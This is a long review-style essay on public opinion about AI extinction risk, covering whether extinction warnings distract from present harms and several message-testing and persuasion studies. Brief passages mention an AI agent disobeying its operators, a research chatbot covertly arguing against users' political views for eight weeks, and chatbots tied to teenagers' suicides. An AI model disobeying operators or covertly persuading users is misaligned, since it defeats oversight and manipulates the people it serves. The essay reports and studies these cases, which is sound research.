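No independent team appears to have repeated the Hoes and Gilardi experiments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review from September 2026, still calls the distraction question contested. It treats their result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but not as settling whether warnings divert funding, expertise or regulators' attention. For the opposing view, it cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can leave a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

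### Newspaper space and online searches

Extinction takes up a fairly small share of news about AI's harms. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model to sort 16,312 articles that described negative effects of AI, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. About half (50.6%) covered societal risks such as job losses and political deception, 32.9% covered legal and rights issues such as privacy and discrimination, and 7.2% covered existential risks. The sorting was rough and most paywalled articles were missing, but only very large errors would reverse that order.

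The environment is more plausibly overlooked, with 1.9% of articles covering it. Right-leaning outlets published a larger share of articles on existential risks than left-leaning outlets (9.1% against 6.8%) and a smaller share on the environment (0.7% against 2.4%). Existential risks may have crowded out the environment in right-leaning outlets, or their editors may just care less about it.

A Spanish study is less reassuring. In *Artificial intelligence in the public debate*, García-Orosa, González-Arias and colleagues (2026) collected 2,705 articles that six Spanish news outlets published in the year after ChatGPT's launch. They found 547 statements about who or what AI put at risk. The largest share, 27.7%, concerned civilisation and humanity, followed by individuals (26.5%) and the economy (17.9%). The researchers suspect that some technology companies promote talk of extinction to divert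 attention from immediate risks and hinder regulation.

Differences in method probably explain part of the gap between 7% and 28%. The Spanish team searched for the word "risk", which nearly always comes up when people discuss extinction, but a reporter can cover a wrongful arrest caused by facial recognition without using it. The Spanish sample also ended in November 2023, so the Statement on AI Risk and the reaction to it make up more of it. How a study defines its categories also affects its figures. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) placed 20% of American articles under AI safety failures and limitations, a category that combined warnings of extinction with complaints that ChatGPT's guardrails break easily.

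None of these shares alone can show crowding out. Suppose a newspaper runs 100 articles a year on AI's harms, 40 of them about bias. Then extinction becomes a big story, and the next year the paper runs 150 articles on AI's harms, 45 of them about bias. The share about bias has fallen from 40% to 30%, but readers are getting more articles about it. To measure crowding out, researchers would need to estimate how many articles about bias the paper would have run without the extinction story.

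Positive coverage of AI may take more space from stories about present harms than extinction warnings do. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found that coverage of AI was largely positive and focused on economics. An editor who wants more stories about biased software could make room by dropping one about a product launch.

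Online searches are a rough measure of what the public pays attention to. Swoboda and colleagues rely on a 2023 forum post that compared Google searches before and after that spring's burst of extinction warnings. Searches for critics such as Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini, and for organisations working on present harms, mostly held steady or rose. The post also used a statistical model to separate interest in extinction from interest in AI generally. More interest in extinction went with less interest in copyright and more in the Algorithmic Justice League, Buolamwini's campaign group. Most other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The author, who worked in AI governance and was closer to the extinction camp, admitted that the model left out other likely causes. The evidence is weak, but a collapse in interest in present harms would probably have shown up.

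### Funding

The same post reports that in 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 to spend over five years. In August 2023, a few months after the Statement on AI Risk, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about four times as much per year. The foundation may have started planning that grant before the warnings, so 2023 was too early to see a slow shift in donors' priorities.

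Later pledges are more informative. According to MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*, ten American foundations committed $500 million over five years in October 2025 to what they called a people-centred future for AI. Their priorities were democracy, education, the arts, labour and security. That covers much more than bias and lost jobs, and a pledge can include money that foundations would have spent anyway. For example, MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People* doesn't make clear whether its grants "in support of" the initiative are additional to the $500 million. Still, a pledge of this size is hard to reconcile with the idea that two years of extinction warnings had cut off funding for other work on AI.

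Extinction warnings and work on present harms are also less likely to compete for money than for newspaper space. Ford and MacArthur have long funded work on civil rights and inequality, while donors such as Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn came to AI through concern about catastrophe. If Tallinn stopped giving to groups that warn about extinction, there's no particular reason to think the money would go to the Algorithmic Justice League. There may be more of a trade-off in how researchers spend their time. Swoboda and colleagues point out that cleaning biased and toxic material out of training data could help with present harms and do nothing about extinction.

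### Lawmakers' time

Swoboda and colleagues break the Distraction Argument into four supposed effects of extinction talk: more hype and investment, technology executives dominating policy debates, companies steering discussion towards the future, and politicians writing laws for future systems. They find little support for any of them. Investment in generative AI did grow almost eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT explains that more simply than fear of extinction does. Co-author Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction, and this is a reason to check the paper's examples independently.

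Recent AI policy offers fairly good evidence that extinction warnings have not displaced attention to present harms. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, issued five months after the Statement on AI Risk, covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job displacement. (President Trump later revoked it.) In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. But California's legislators had spent time on the vetoed bill, and nobody knows what they would otherwise have done with that time.

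The British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 is the best example of extinction warnings crowding out present harms. A summit has a fixed number of sessions, and three of its four roundtables on risks were about subjects related to extinction or catastrophe. The fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers defended this by saying that other international bodies and national governments were already dealing with present harms, which is a reasonable defence if they were.

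*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts a House of Lords warning that exaggerated fears about human survival must not distract policymakers from immediate problems. The paper adds that even the usual lists of immediate harms don't adequately describe what poorer countries face.

At least one prominent critic has changed his mind. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for debunking claims about AI, praised the Hoes and Gilardi paper and said he had concluded more than a year earlier that he had been wrong about the distraction argument. He no longer believed the policy version either. He thought the people campaigning on extinction and those campaigning on present harms had often benefited from each other's efforts, though they were generally unwilling to work together. This is one person's reading of events, but he had no obvious reason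 to want it to be true.

### What is left of the objection

Extinction warnings probably don't make people care less about present harms, at least when the warnings are brief and for the kind of concern that surveys measure. There is also little evidence that they generally draw news coverage or funding away from present harms, though the studies are too weak to rule out a modest effect. The distraction objection is strongest where someone has to divide a fixed amount of time or space, as the summit's organisers did.

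Video makers often have to choose which AI risks to cover. A commenter who writes that a video about extinction "distracts from the real problems" is probably wrong if they mean that it makes most viewers less concerned about those problems. But if a channel makes only one video about AI this year, covering extinction leaves less time for deepfakes or lost jobs. Whether that is a bad choice depends partly on which subject would lead more viewers to act, which Hoes and Gilardi's risk ratings don't measure.

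## Two message tests that ranked extinction last

Two groups have run message tests to find out which AI risks make people want to act. Trippenbach and colleagues tested Americans in October 2025, and Social Change Lab tested British adults in a study dated March 2026. Extinction came last in both. These results are decent evidence that other subjects appeal to more people, but they don't show that hearing about extinction has no effect, let alone that it makes people less likely to act. Some campaigners, and at least one prominent opponent of theirs, still treat the results as proof that extinction messages fail.

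### How MaxDiff scores a message

Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They kept the messages about the same length so that people wouldn't favour one just for being shorter.

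To find out, they used *MaxDiff*, short for maximum difference scaling. Each question showed a respondent four randomly chosen messages from the 18, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. Each of the 1,063 respondents answered 15 questions.

The simplest way to score a message is to take the number of times people picked it as best, subtract the number of times they picked it as worst, and divide by the number of times it appeared:

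score = (best − worst) / appearances

Each of the 1,063 people answered 15 questions with four messages per question, so messages appeared 63,780 times in total, or about 3,543 times each. Suppose people picked one message as best 700 times and as worst 1,100 times (invented figures). Its score would be (700 − 1,100) / 3,543, or about −0.11. Scores can range from −1, if people picked a message as worst every time it appeared, to 1, if they picked it as best every time.

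When people rate each message out of ten, many give high ratings to everything, and one person's 7 may mean the same as another's 9. Asking them to pick a best and a worst avoids both problems, and it's much easier for them than putting 18 messages in order.

However, the scores only compare the messages with one another. Respondents pick one best and one worst message in every question, so the average score across the 18 messages is always about zero. Some messages would therefore score below zero even if all 18 moved people to write to Congress, and the scores could look the same if all 18 were useless.

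A message can also get a negative score even though a sizeable group of people like it. In the invented example, people picked the message as the best of four about 20% of the times they saw it, compared with the 25% expected from picking at random. Unlike a dial test, MaxDiff can't show which part of a message put people off, because they judge each message as a whole.

### What Americans chose

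Jobs had the highest average score, followed by children and then weapons of mass destruction. People tended to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the worst, and existential risk scored lowest of all. Preferences varied by age, sex and vote:

- People aged 65 and over responded most strongly to children and jobs.
- People aged 25 to 34 responded most strongly to inequality, and those aged 35 to 44 paid more attention to mental health.
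- Women were keener than men on messages about children. People who weren't parents still ranked that theme second.
- Weapons of mass destruction did best among Trump voters and the oldest respondents.
- Existential risk came last or second-last in most groups, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The paper's abstract goes further, calling existential risk the lowest-performing theme across all demographics. The exception, people aged 18 to 24, could matter to video makers, whose viewers are often young. But probably only a little over 100 of the 1,063 respondents were in that age group, so its ranking is much less certain than the overall one.

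Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that people respond to concrete risks in their own lives. But weapons of mass destruction ranked third, which fits this conclusion poorly, since far more Americans have first-hand experience of mental illness or inequality than of a chemical attack. The researchers suggest that worries about global security raised the score. If they are right, a theme's score depends on the news as well as on how close the subject is to daily life. Extinction might score better now, because they collected their answers on 20 and 21 October 2025, nearly a year before AI companies' own warnings filled the news in September 2026.

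The top ranking for jobs may also be less useful to campaigners than it looks, because people can find a message the most compelling and still not take political action. In focus groups, people cared a lot about losing work to AI but rarely connected it with politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position.

### Three messages for each theme

Three messages are a small sample of what a campaigner could say about a subject, and a single bad one can lower a theme's average. One of the mental health messages was a first-person line about an AI therapist that "made me doubt what's even real anymore". People disliked it so much that the theme's average fell below zero. The other two averaged about zero, which would have put the theme near the middle.

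The same could have happened to extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that the theme matters more than the wording, because jobs and children did well however the team presented them. That is fairly good evidence about jobs and children, and the scores for the three messages about children were especially close. It doesn't rule out a much better extinction message that the team didn't think of. They acknowledge that they could compare only a few of the many possible messages.

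A fairer test of the theme would use 20 or 30 extinction messages by different writers, including campaigners who believe the risk is real. If the best of them still scored below an average message about jobs, poor wording would be an unlikely explanation.

### The Social Change Lab trial

Social Change Lab's trial used a different method. In its funding proposal on Manifund, the group described a split-sample experiment, in which different people read about different harms, such as job losses, AI warfare, surveillance and existential risks. It planned eight conditions and about 1,600 participants, but the British trial ended up with 3,467 adults. The researchers also preregistered the trial, recording their plans before collecting the data, so they had less freedom to pick whichever analysis gave the most striking result.

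Participants spent time reading about a harm and then said how willing they were to act. This is closer than MaxDiff to how people come across a campaign, because someone who sees an advert about job losses doesn't usually see three rival adverts beside it.

A tech founder who wants campaigners to lead with present harms summarised the results as scores on an index of willingness to act. Environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, relationship harms 38 and human extinction 14.

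It is tempting to read these scores as meaning that 14% of people would act on extinction, or that extinction is a seventh as effective as the environment. Neither follows. A top score of exactly 100 suggests that Social Change Lab stretched the original answers to fit a new scale. Rescaling keeps the order of the harms but hides the size of the differences between them. The table shows two invented sets of answers that would both produce scores of 100 and 14:

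| What the index could mean | Willing to act after reading about the environment | Willing to act after reading about extinction | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 stands for 40% willing, 100 for 45% | 45% | 40.7% | 4.3 points |
| 0 stands for 20% willing, 100 for 60% | 60% | 25.6% | 34.4 points |

A campaigner who cares mainly about extinction would lose very little by talking about it if the answers looked like the first row, but would lose more than half of their potential supporters if the answers looked like the second. The index alone doesn't show which row is closer to the truth.

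The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) reports that AI-enabled warfare, such as drones that choose targets without proper human oversight, caused the greatest concern in Social Change Lab's research. The network infers from this that warfare is the harm most likely to prompt protest. But people were apparently most willing to act on the environment. They may feel that they can do something about a local data centre but not about a foreign army's drones.

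More than a quarter of participants also signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the study. To tell which harm led people to sign, we would need the share who signed in each group, not just the total. If the trial had eight equal groups, each would have about 430 people, and the margin of error on the difference between two groups would be about six percentage points, so smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

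### Why the two tests disagree about the top

Both tests ranked extinction last, but their other rankings mostly differ. Jobs came first in the American test but well behind the environment in the British one, perhaps mainly because the environment wasn't one of the six American themes. Children, who came second in the American test, weren't a separate subject in the British trial, which covered relationships more generally. A theme's rank depends partly on what else the researchers included, so it's risky to conclude that jobs or the environment is the best subject overall.

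Timing probably matters too. During the British fieldwork, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, caused a scandal by producing sexualised images of real people. Anger about child safety reportedly surged in participants' written answers in the week at the height of the scandal. The ranking could be out of date for a campaign that used it a year later.

Extinction came last in two countries, by two methods and against two different sets of alternatives, which makes the result more convincing. An organisation with one sentence to persuade a random adult to sign a petition about AI should probably use another subject.

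### Comparisons with people who read nothing

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, report a preregistered experiment on messages about AI's environmental impact. They randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to five groups. Two groups read a short text about AI's environmental benefits, such as cutting energy use in buildings. Two others read about its environmental harms, such as electricity consumption comparable to that of whole countries. The control group read nothing.

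Within each pair, one text came from a scientist and the other from a news outlet. This made almost no difference, so Brodeur and colleagues also combined the groups. The table shows how the average answer differed from the control group's:

| Question | After reading about costs | After reading about benefits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI's effect on the environment | −29.4 | +20.5 |
| AI's effect on humanity | −10.5 | +1.8 |
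| Support for environmental regulation of AI companies | +5.4 | −4.2 |
| Support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling | −6.3 | +15.4 |
| Intention to use AI in future | −9.3 | −0.6 |

Answers about the environment and regulation ran from −100 to 100. The average belief about AI's effect on the environment was slightly positive in the control group, at 8.5, but about −21 among people who read the text about costs. Support for regulation rose only from about 42 to 47. So a message can greatly change what people believe about AI while barely changing what they want the government to do.

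The rise in support for regulation is also borderline. Brodeur and colleagues tested only for a rise and got a P value of 0.027. A test for a change in either direction would have given about 0.054, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Their choice was legitimate because they had registered the predicted direction beforehand, but a replication would be useful.

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) tested messages about jobs in a late 2024 survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read a statement in which a fictional politician predicted that AI and automation would reduce jobs and worsen working conditions, and promised to protect workers. The statement raised the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, from 64% in the control group.

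Other groups read an optimistic statement or one that balanced AI's good and bad effects, and both made people about 3 points less willing to sign a petition. Battiston and colleagues conclude that turning AI into a political issue reduces mobilisation overall. Almost 43% of all participants said they intended to sign a petition, but only about 3% did. To sign, they had to follow a link to Change.org at the end of the survey, and many probably couldn't be bothered. The British trial's figure was much higher, at over a quarter, and part of the gap may come from how easy each petition was to sign.

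These two experiments suggest that even messages on topics near the top of the rankings move policy views by only a few points. Neither experiment included an extinction message. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments did, but they measured how people rated the risks, not whether people would act.

### Whether campaigners should stop mentioning extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues write that existential risk "is not an effective theme for engaging the public". A MaxDiff test can't establish this. Suppose 20% of people who read no message would sign a petition, 24% would sign after reading about extinction, and 30% would sign after reading about jobs. Extinction would rank last of the two messages, but it would still have added four signatures for every hundred people who read about it.

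People who sign a petition because they worry about jobs may want retraining schemes, while those who sign because they worry about extinction are more likely to want limits on the most powerful AI. A group that wants those limits could reasonably prefer 24 signatures from people worried about extinction to 30 from people worried about jobs. Rankings of average appeal are also little help in finding a committed minority. ControlAI has persuaded tens of thousands of people to write to lawmakers while campaigning mainly on extinction. This shows that the topic doesn't put everyone off, though nobody knows how many people would have written about jobs.

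Neither test included combinations of messages. A video could begin with a chatbot that harmed a teenager, explain that its makers don't fully understand or control it, and end with what could happen when such systems become far more capable. The tests provide some support for opening with the teenager, but no evidence that cutting the ending would help.

Advocates of present-harm messages also compare PauseAI's biggest protest, which drew about 300 people to London in February 2026, with a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, which got more than 1,800 signatures. But marching through London takes far more effort than signing a petition, and people who live near a proposed data centre have a specific decision to fight. According to PauseAI UK, equal numbers of marchers came from PauseAI and from Pull the Plug, a group that campaigns on existing harms, so the low turnout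 can't be attributed to the extinction message alone. The Seismic Foundation's claim that concern about losing control of AI has almost halved often appears alongside this argument and is no stronger.

Both tests come from organisations with an interest in campaigning. Trippenbach and colleagues describe their paper as a joint project of the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. The result suited the Seismic Foundation's approach, but Trippenbach and colleagues also write that catastrophic risks are real and that policy should address them, so they had no obvious wish to see extinction come last. In its Manifund proposal, Social Change Lab promised to advise at least two major AI advocacy organisations and brief at least five large funders. Clients like these want clear recommendations, so "lead with the environment" is an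 easier result to deliver than "the differences were small".

### Why extinction might put people off

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons for extinction's poor performance:

- Reminders of death make people anxious, and they respond by dismissing the reminder and holding on more tightly to what they already believe. Psychologists call this idea terror management theory.
- People underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps doubling. A story in which AI rapidly improves itself therefore feels unrealistic.
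- People engage more with information that they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

The paper calls this application of the research "inferential" and acknowledges that no direct experimental evidence supports it for AI. MaxDiff records which messages people choose but not why. Someone might reject an extinction message because it frightens them, because they think it's false, or because they can't see what a petition would do about it. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 survey, many people gave the second reason or thought other problems mattered more.

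The explanation about death fits the paper's own results badly. Weapons of mass destruction are a clear reminder of death, but they came third. Focus group participants also kept bringing up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues treat the strong reaction to these deaths as a reason to talk about children.

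The idea that people need a personal connection explains the results better. It can account for how messages about jobs and children performed, and possibly those about weapons. In a footnote about *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, the researchers argue that Hiroshima and the bombing of other cities in the Second World War gave audiences something real to picture. If they are right, extinction messages might work better when they start from an incident that has already happened, such as an AI agent disobeying its operators. A researcher could test this cheaply by comparing two versions of the same warning, one with an incident and one without.

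Google searches provide some further support. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the Statement on AI Risk, while searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025, when Raine's death was in the news. Searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time. But people search for whatever is in the news, and the researchers warn that a jump in searches doesn't predict lasting mobilisation.

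### The dispute over choosing messages by test result

Campaigners who accept the rankings want to lead with whatever harm moves each audience and keep testing as opinion changes. Many of them still worry most about extinction. They hope a parent who starts out angry about chatbots will help create rules that also make catastrophe less likely.

In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026), Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who runs an AI education company and invests in AI start-ups, objects to organisations that survey the public to find "whatever messages will turn people against AI". He says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He cites a large study by an unnamed British group whose results match Social Change Lab's, and expects a flood of arguments about warfare and the environment because those did well.

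Ng mainly worries that effective messages can lead to bad laws. His example is nuclear power. In his account, oil companies spent years stoking public fear of it, so countries built fewer reactors and burned more fossil fuel, and millions of people died early from air pollution. He also thinks the public already has a far worse view of data centres' environmental impact than the facts justify.

If he is right about data centres, the top subject in the British index got part of its score from a misunderstanding, and a campaign that used it could spread that misunderstanding further. Message tests measure how well people receive a claim, not whether it's true, so a campaign has to check that a claim is true before testing it.

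But Ng, like some campaigners, reads too much into the rankings when he says the study found that the extinction argument "has largely failed". He has an interest in light regulation, just as the campaigners have an interest in raising alarm.

This objection is older than the switch to present harms. The technology newsletter Ben's Bites summarised an earlier version by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, whose AI Panic blog Ng credits for the British study. Weiss-Blatt criticised the Campaign for AI Safety and the Existential Risk Observatory, two groups that had tested which narratives best convinced people that AI would cause extinction and adjusted their messages to people's age, gender and politics. So critics have attacked campaigners both for testing extinction messages and for using tests to move away from them.

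A group can honestly choose which of its sincere worries to mention first, as charities, companies and politicians all do. It misleads people when it makes a claim it doesn't believe or hides what it wants. Someone who signs a petition about a data centre's water use might feel tricked to learn that the organisers care mostly about superintelligence. A group can reduce this problem by stating its main aim where signatories will see it, and by dropping any claim it wouldn't defend if the claim had tested badly.

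Message research can also serve people who don't want to raise alarm. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends moving away from narratives of inevitable harm and explaining how people can design AI to reduce bias and serve the public. A campaigner following this advice would avoid any message that makes harm sound unavoidable, whether the harm is extinction or lost jobs.

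### Whether support carries over

Leading with present harms helps prevent a catastrophe only if the support it wins extends to rules that would prevent one. Trippenbach and colleagues think it can, because anger about chatbots and suicide could lead to safety testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would also help against larger dangers. They compare this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy merged into a single cause, "the environment".

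They also say it may not happen. Campaigns could get no further than parental controls or age limits for chatbots, which might calm the public without giving anyone the power to inspect advanced AI. Companies could fight back by calling the whole subject a moral panic.

A company can settle a complaint about data centres without reducing the larger risk from AI. The Contentious Politics of AI Network reports that after protests about electricity prices, Anthropic pledged to cover the extra energy costs its data centres create, and most of the big technology companies then signed a similar pledge. This may be good for households, but it doesn't affect whether anyone can control the AI running in those data centres. A resident who objected only to the bill has no further reason to campaign.

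There is some evidence that people's attitudes carry over from one AI issue to another. In the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, reading about AI's environmental costs also made people gloomier about its effect on humanity, by 10.5 points. It seemed to make them gloomier about their own lives and work too, but those two results disappeared when the researchers didn't adjust for participants' backgrounds. A darker view of AI might make people more open to strict rules, but the researchers didn't ask about rules on dangerous AI.

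Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports that respondents supported six AI policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. A campaign for a policy like a compulsory "kill switch" might therefore not need to mention extinction.

That would be harder to do for ControlAI's proposed ban on superintelligence. Someone who joined a campaign to protect children from chatbots could get everything they asked for while companies kept building superintelligence. They might see no reason to object unless somebody had told them why superintelligence could be dangerous.

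## What happens when people hear the whole argument

The extinction messages that Trippenbach and colleagues tested were too short to explain why AI might escape human control. A full explanation might persuade more people, or just give them more to disagree with. Several researchers and a blogger have tried giving one, using essays, news videos, lists of arguments and an hour-long public event. Most found that people became more worried about AI, but studies with weaker designs tended to find bigger effects.

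### Essays tested against a placebo

Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment* (2016) is the oldest of these studies and has the strongest design. The blogger Scott Alexander invited any reader to read an essay on AI risk and answer some questions. The last digit of a person's birth date decided which of five essays they read. Birth dates have nothing to do with opinions about AI, so this was about as good as random assignment. Four of the essays argued that AI could be dangerous, and the fifth, a placebo, was about whether we live in a computer simulation.

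Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* describes an experiment with about 3,000 participants. Their concern about AI risk rose by an average of half a point on a ten-point scale. Readers of the four AI essays ended up more concerned than the placebo group, by more than chance would explain, but no essay was clearly more effective than the others. About two-thirds of the effect remained a month later, although roughly a third of participants didn't return for the follow-up.

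Alexander also worried that people who had just given a number would feel they ought to raise it, so half of the participants answered questions only after reading. Their results were much the same.

However, the participants were fans of the blog, and only about 2% had never heard of the debate over AI risk. One reader suggested that people may have agreed with the essays partly to be polite to a writer they liked. The placebo couldn't rule this out, since most people could presumably tell whether they had read a warning about AI. And in 2016 hardly anyone had talked to a capable chatbot. The experiment is good evidence that an essay can shift opinion a little and that some of the shift lasts, but it isn't a reliable guide to how big the shift would be today.

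### The AI Impacts surveys

In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, Grace and Young (2024) describe a survey they ran in four versions for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. They questioned about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the largest version. Each person estimated how likely very advanced AI was to make humanity go extinct or lose most of its power, read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was, and then estimated the likelihood again. One of the eleven was a control. Grace and Young introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

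In the first results, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them, often after calling the argument fairly compelling. Grace and Young think this happened because they had listed counterarguments under each argument. When they removed the counterarguments, estimates rose slightly overall. In the largest version, 20% of people raised their estimates and 15% lowered them, and the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

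Even that small rise is uncertain. Among 500 people, about 100 went up and 75 went down. If each person who changed their answer had been equally likely to go up or down, a gap at least that large would still occur about one time in 15.

The effect of the counterarguments looks larger, but it comes from a handful of people. Grace and Young also removed the counterarguments between versions instead of randomly choosing who saw them. Still, if unanswered objections can reverse the effect of an argument, a test that leaves them out will overstate how well the argument works. Many people who watch a YouTube video read the comments right afterward, and those are often full of unanswered objections.

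The argument about music ranked third for compellingness but third from last for raising people's estimates. One participant rated an argument four out of five for compellingness, then cut their estimate from 26% to zero. Even the largest version had only about 45 people per argument, so the exact rankings don't mean much. Still, these results are a reason to be careful with tests like MaxDiff, which rank messages by how compelling people find them.

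### What a stated probability means

Grace and Young had some people type a number, while others moved a slider or pressed a button showing a range. People changed their answers most often with the slider, probably because it's hard to hit the same spot twice, so some of them may not have changed their minds. People who had buttons gave much lower estimates before they had read anything. According to Young, low answers seemed more acceptable to them because the buttons included "under 1%" and "1–5%".

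The organisers of a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity found a far bigger effect of this kind. When they asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages, the typical estimate of the risk fell by a factor of nearly a million. One organiser writes in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* that the size of the effect surprised them, and that they expect it to be smaller among experts, most of whom have thought about the question before.

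Most people probably come up with a probability of extinction only when a pollster asks, and they take hints from the answer choices. The average estimate in the AI Impacts surveys was 24% and the median was 11%, but both could easily have been lower with different choices. It's therefore risky to compare probabilities from different surveys, or to say that the public believes there is a one-in-four chance of extinction.

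Comparing two randomly chosen groups is safer because both answer in the same format. Even then, the direction of a change is more trustworthy than its exact size.

Numbers inside a message can have the same effect. The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates, below even the argument about music. It gave 5% as an example of the probability that experts assign to extinction. Over half of the participants had probably started above that, and one reader of the results suggested that they lowered their answers to match the experts. A 5% chance of extinction, which a campaigner might expect to horrify people, can therefore reassure someone who has just estimated 20%.

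### Before and after a talk at Harvard

The AI Impacts surveys at least included a control argument, whereas many studies have no comparison group and only ask people the same questions before and after a message.

People's answers can change even if the message persuades nobody. They may guess what the researchers want to hear, or think harder the second time. People whose first answer was unusually high or low also tend to give a more ordinary one the next time, an effect called *regression to the mean*. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of whether conversations with AI weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories, deals with this by having a control group talk to the AI about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs.

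*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) had no such group. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk on the book's argument at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

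The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people whose before and after answers could be matched, the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of these, 29 gave a higher answer afterwards, 6 gave a lower one and 54 didn't change.

The average is a better guide than the median to how much the audience as a whole moved. Kestin and Soares also report that the median rose from 50% to 70%, which sounds much more impressive. But people chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the researchers counted each answer as the middle of its range. The median could therefore only stay the same or jump to the middle of another range, and a few people crossing the 60% line may have been enough to move it.

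People who knew less about the subject moved more:

| Familiarity before the event | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This is plausible, since newcomers were hearing most of the arguments for the first time. The fall among self-described experts comes from two people, so it means very little. The survey asked about familiarity only after the event, so someone who found the talk a revelation may have decided that they hadn't known much beforehand. That would make newcomers look more persuadable than they are.

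The bigger problem is that these people had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title. When they arrived, 93% of those 89 already agreed with the Statement on AI Risk, compared with 70% of voters in a 2023 national poll. Even those who knew only a little about the subject started with estimates similar to everyone else's. They were new to the arguments, but they weren't sceptics, so the 12-point rise may be a poor guide to how a sceptical newcomer would react.

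About 180 people attended and 129 took the first survey, but 40 of those 129 have no matching second answer. If they left early because the talk annoyed them, the reported rise is too large. But those 40 would have had to lower their estimates by about 14 points each for the average among all 129 to stay flat. That seems unlikely, so dropouts probably account for some of the rise but not all of it. Social pressure is harder to rule out. The survey was anonymous, but people answered just after an hour with the speaker.

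Estimates rose at Harvard even though Kestin raised counterarguments, whereas they fell in the AI Impacts survey that listed them. The audiences were very different, but Soares could also answer each objection, while the survey included no replies. One reader of Grace and Young's results proposed adding a reply to each counterargument. Nobody seems to have used random assignment to test how such replies affect estimates of AI risk, and the result would help anyone deciding whether to answer critics in a video.

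The people at Harvard also heard the argument for an hour, which few online viewers would do. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes an experiment in which a chatbot quietly argued against people's views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up, and after eight weeks this had little effect. The researchers think survey experiments probably overstate how persuasive chatbots are in daily life, because a chatbot can't make its users sit through an openly persuasive conversation the way those experiments do.

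### Two older studies and the trouble with self-reports

The Existential Risk Observatory ran a larger before-and-after study in December 2022. It showed news articles or videos about AI risk to 500 Americans and Dutch people, and their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. That is about five times the rise in the AI Impacts surveys. The materials and questions differed, so the lack of a control group may explain only part of the gap. The Observatory also didn't check whether the effect lasted.

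*Effective AI Outreach* reports the most impressive figure, but from the weakest design. In Wilson's pilot study, 100 Americans read one of four short texts about AI risk, and 79% said that it had made them more concerned. The whole survey took three minutes on average. Wilson concluded that public opinion on AI risk is highly tractable, meaning easy to influence.

Wilson's study had several problems. Twenty of the participants were friends and family. Wilson assigned the four texts at random, but there was no control group that read something unrelated. The differences between the texts' effects could have been due to chance. The answer choices were also lopsided, with three degrees of "more concerned" and only one of "less concerned".

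But the main fault is that Wilson only asked people whether the text had changed their concern, and never measured that concern before or after they read it. Graham and Coppock (2021) show in *Asking About Attitude Change* that people often answer such questions by saying what they think overall. In a 2017 poll in Alabama, 29% of voters said that allegations of sexual misconduct against Roy Moore, a Senate candidate, made them more likely to support him. Most of them probably meant that they supported him anyway.

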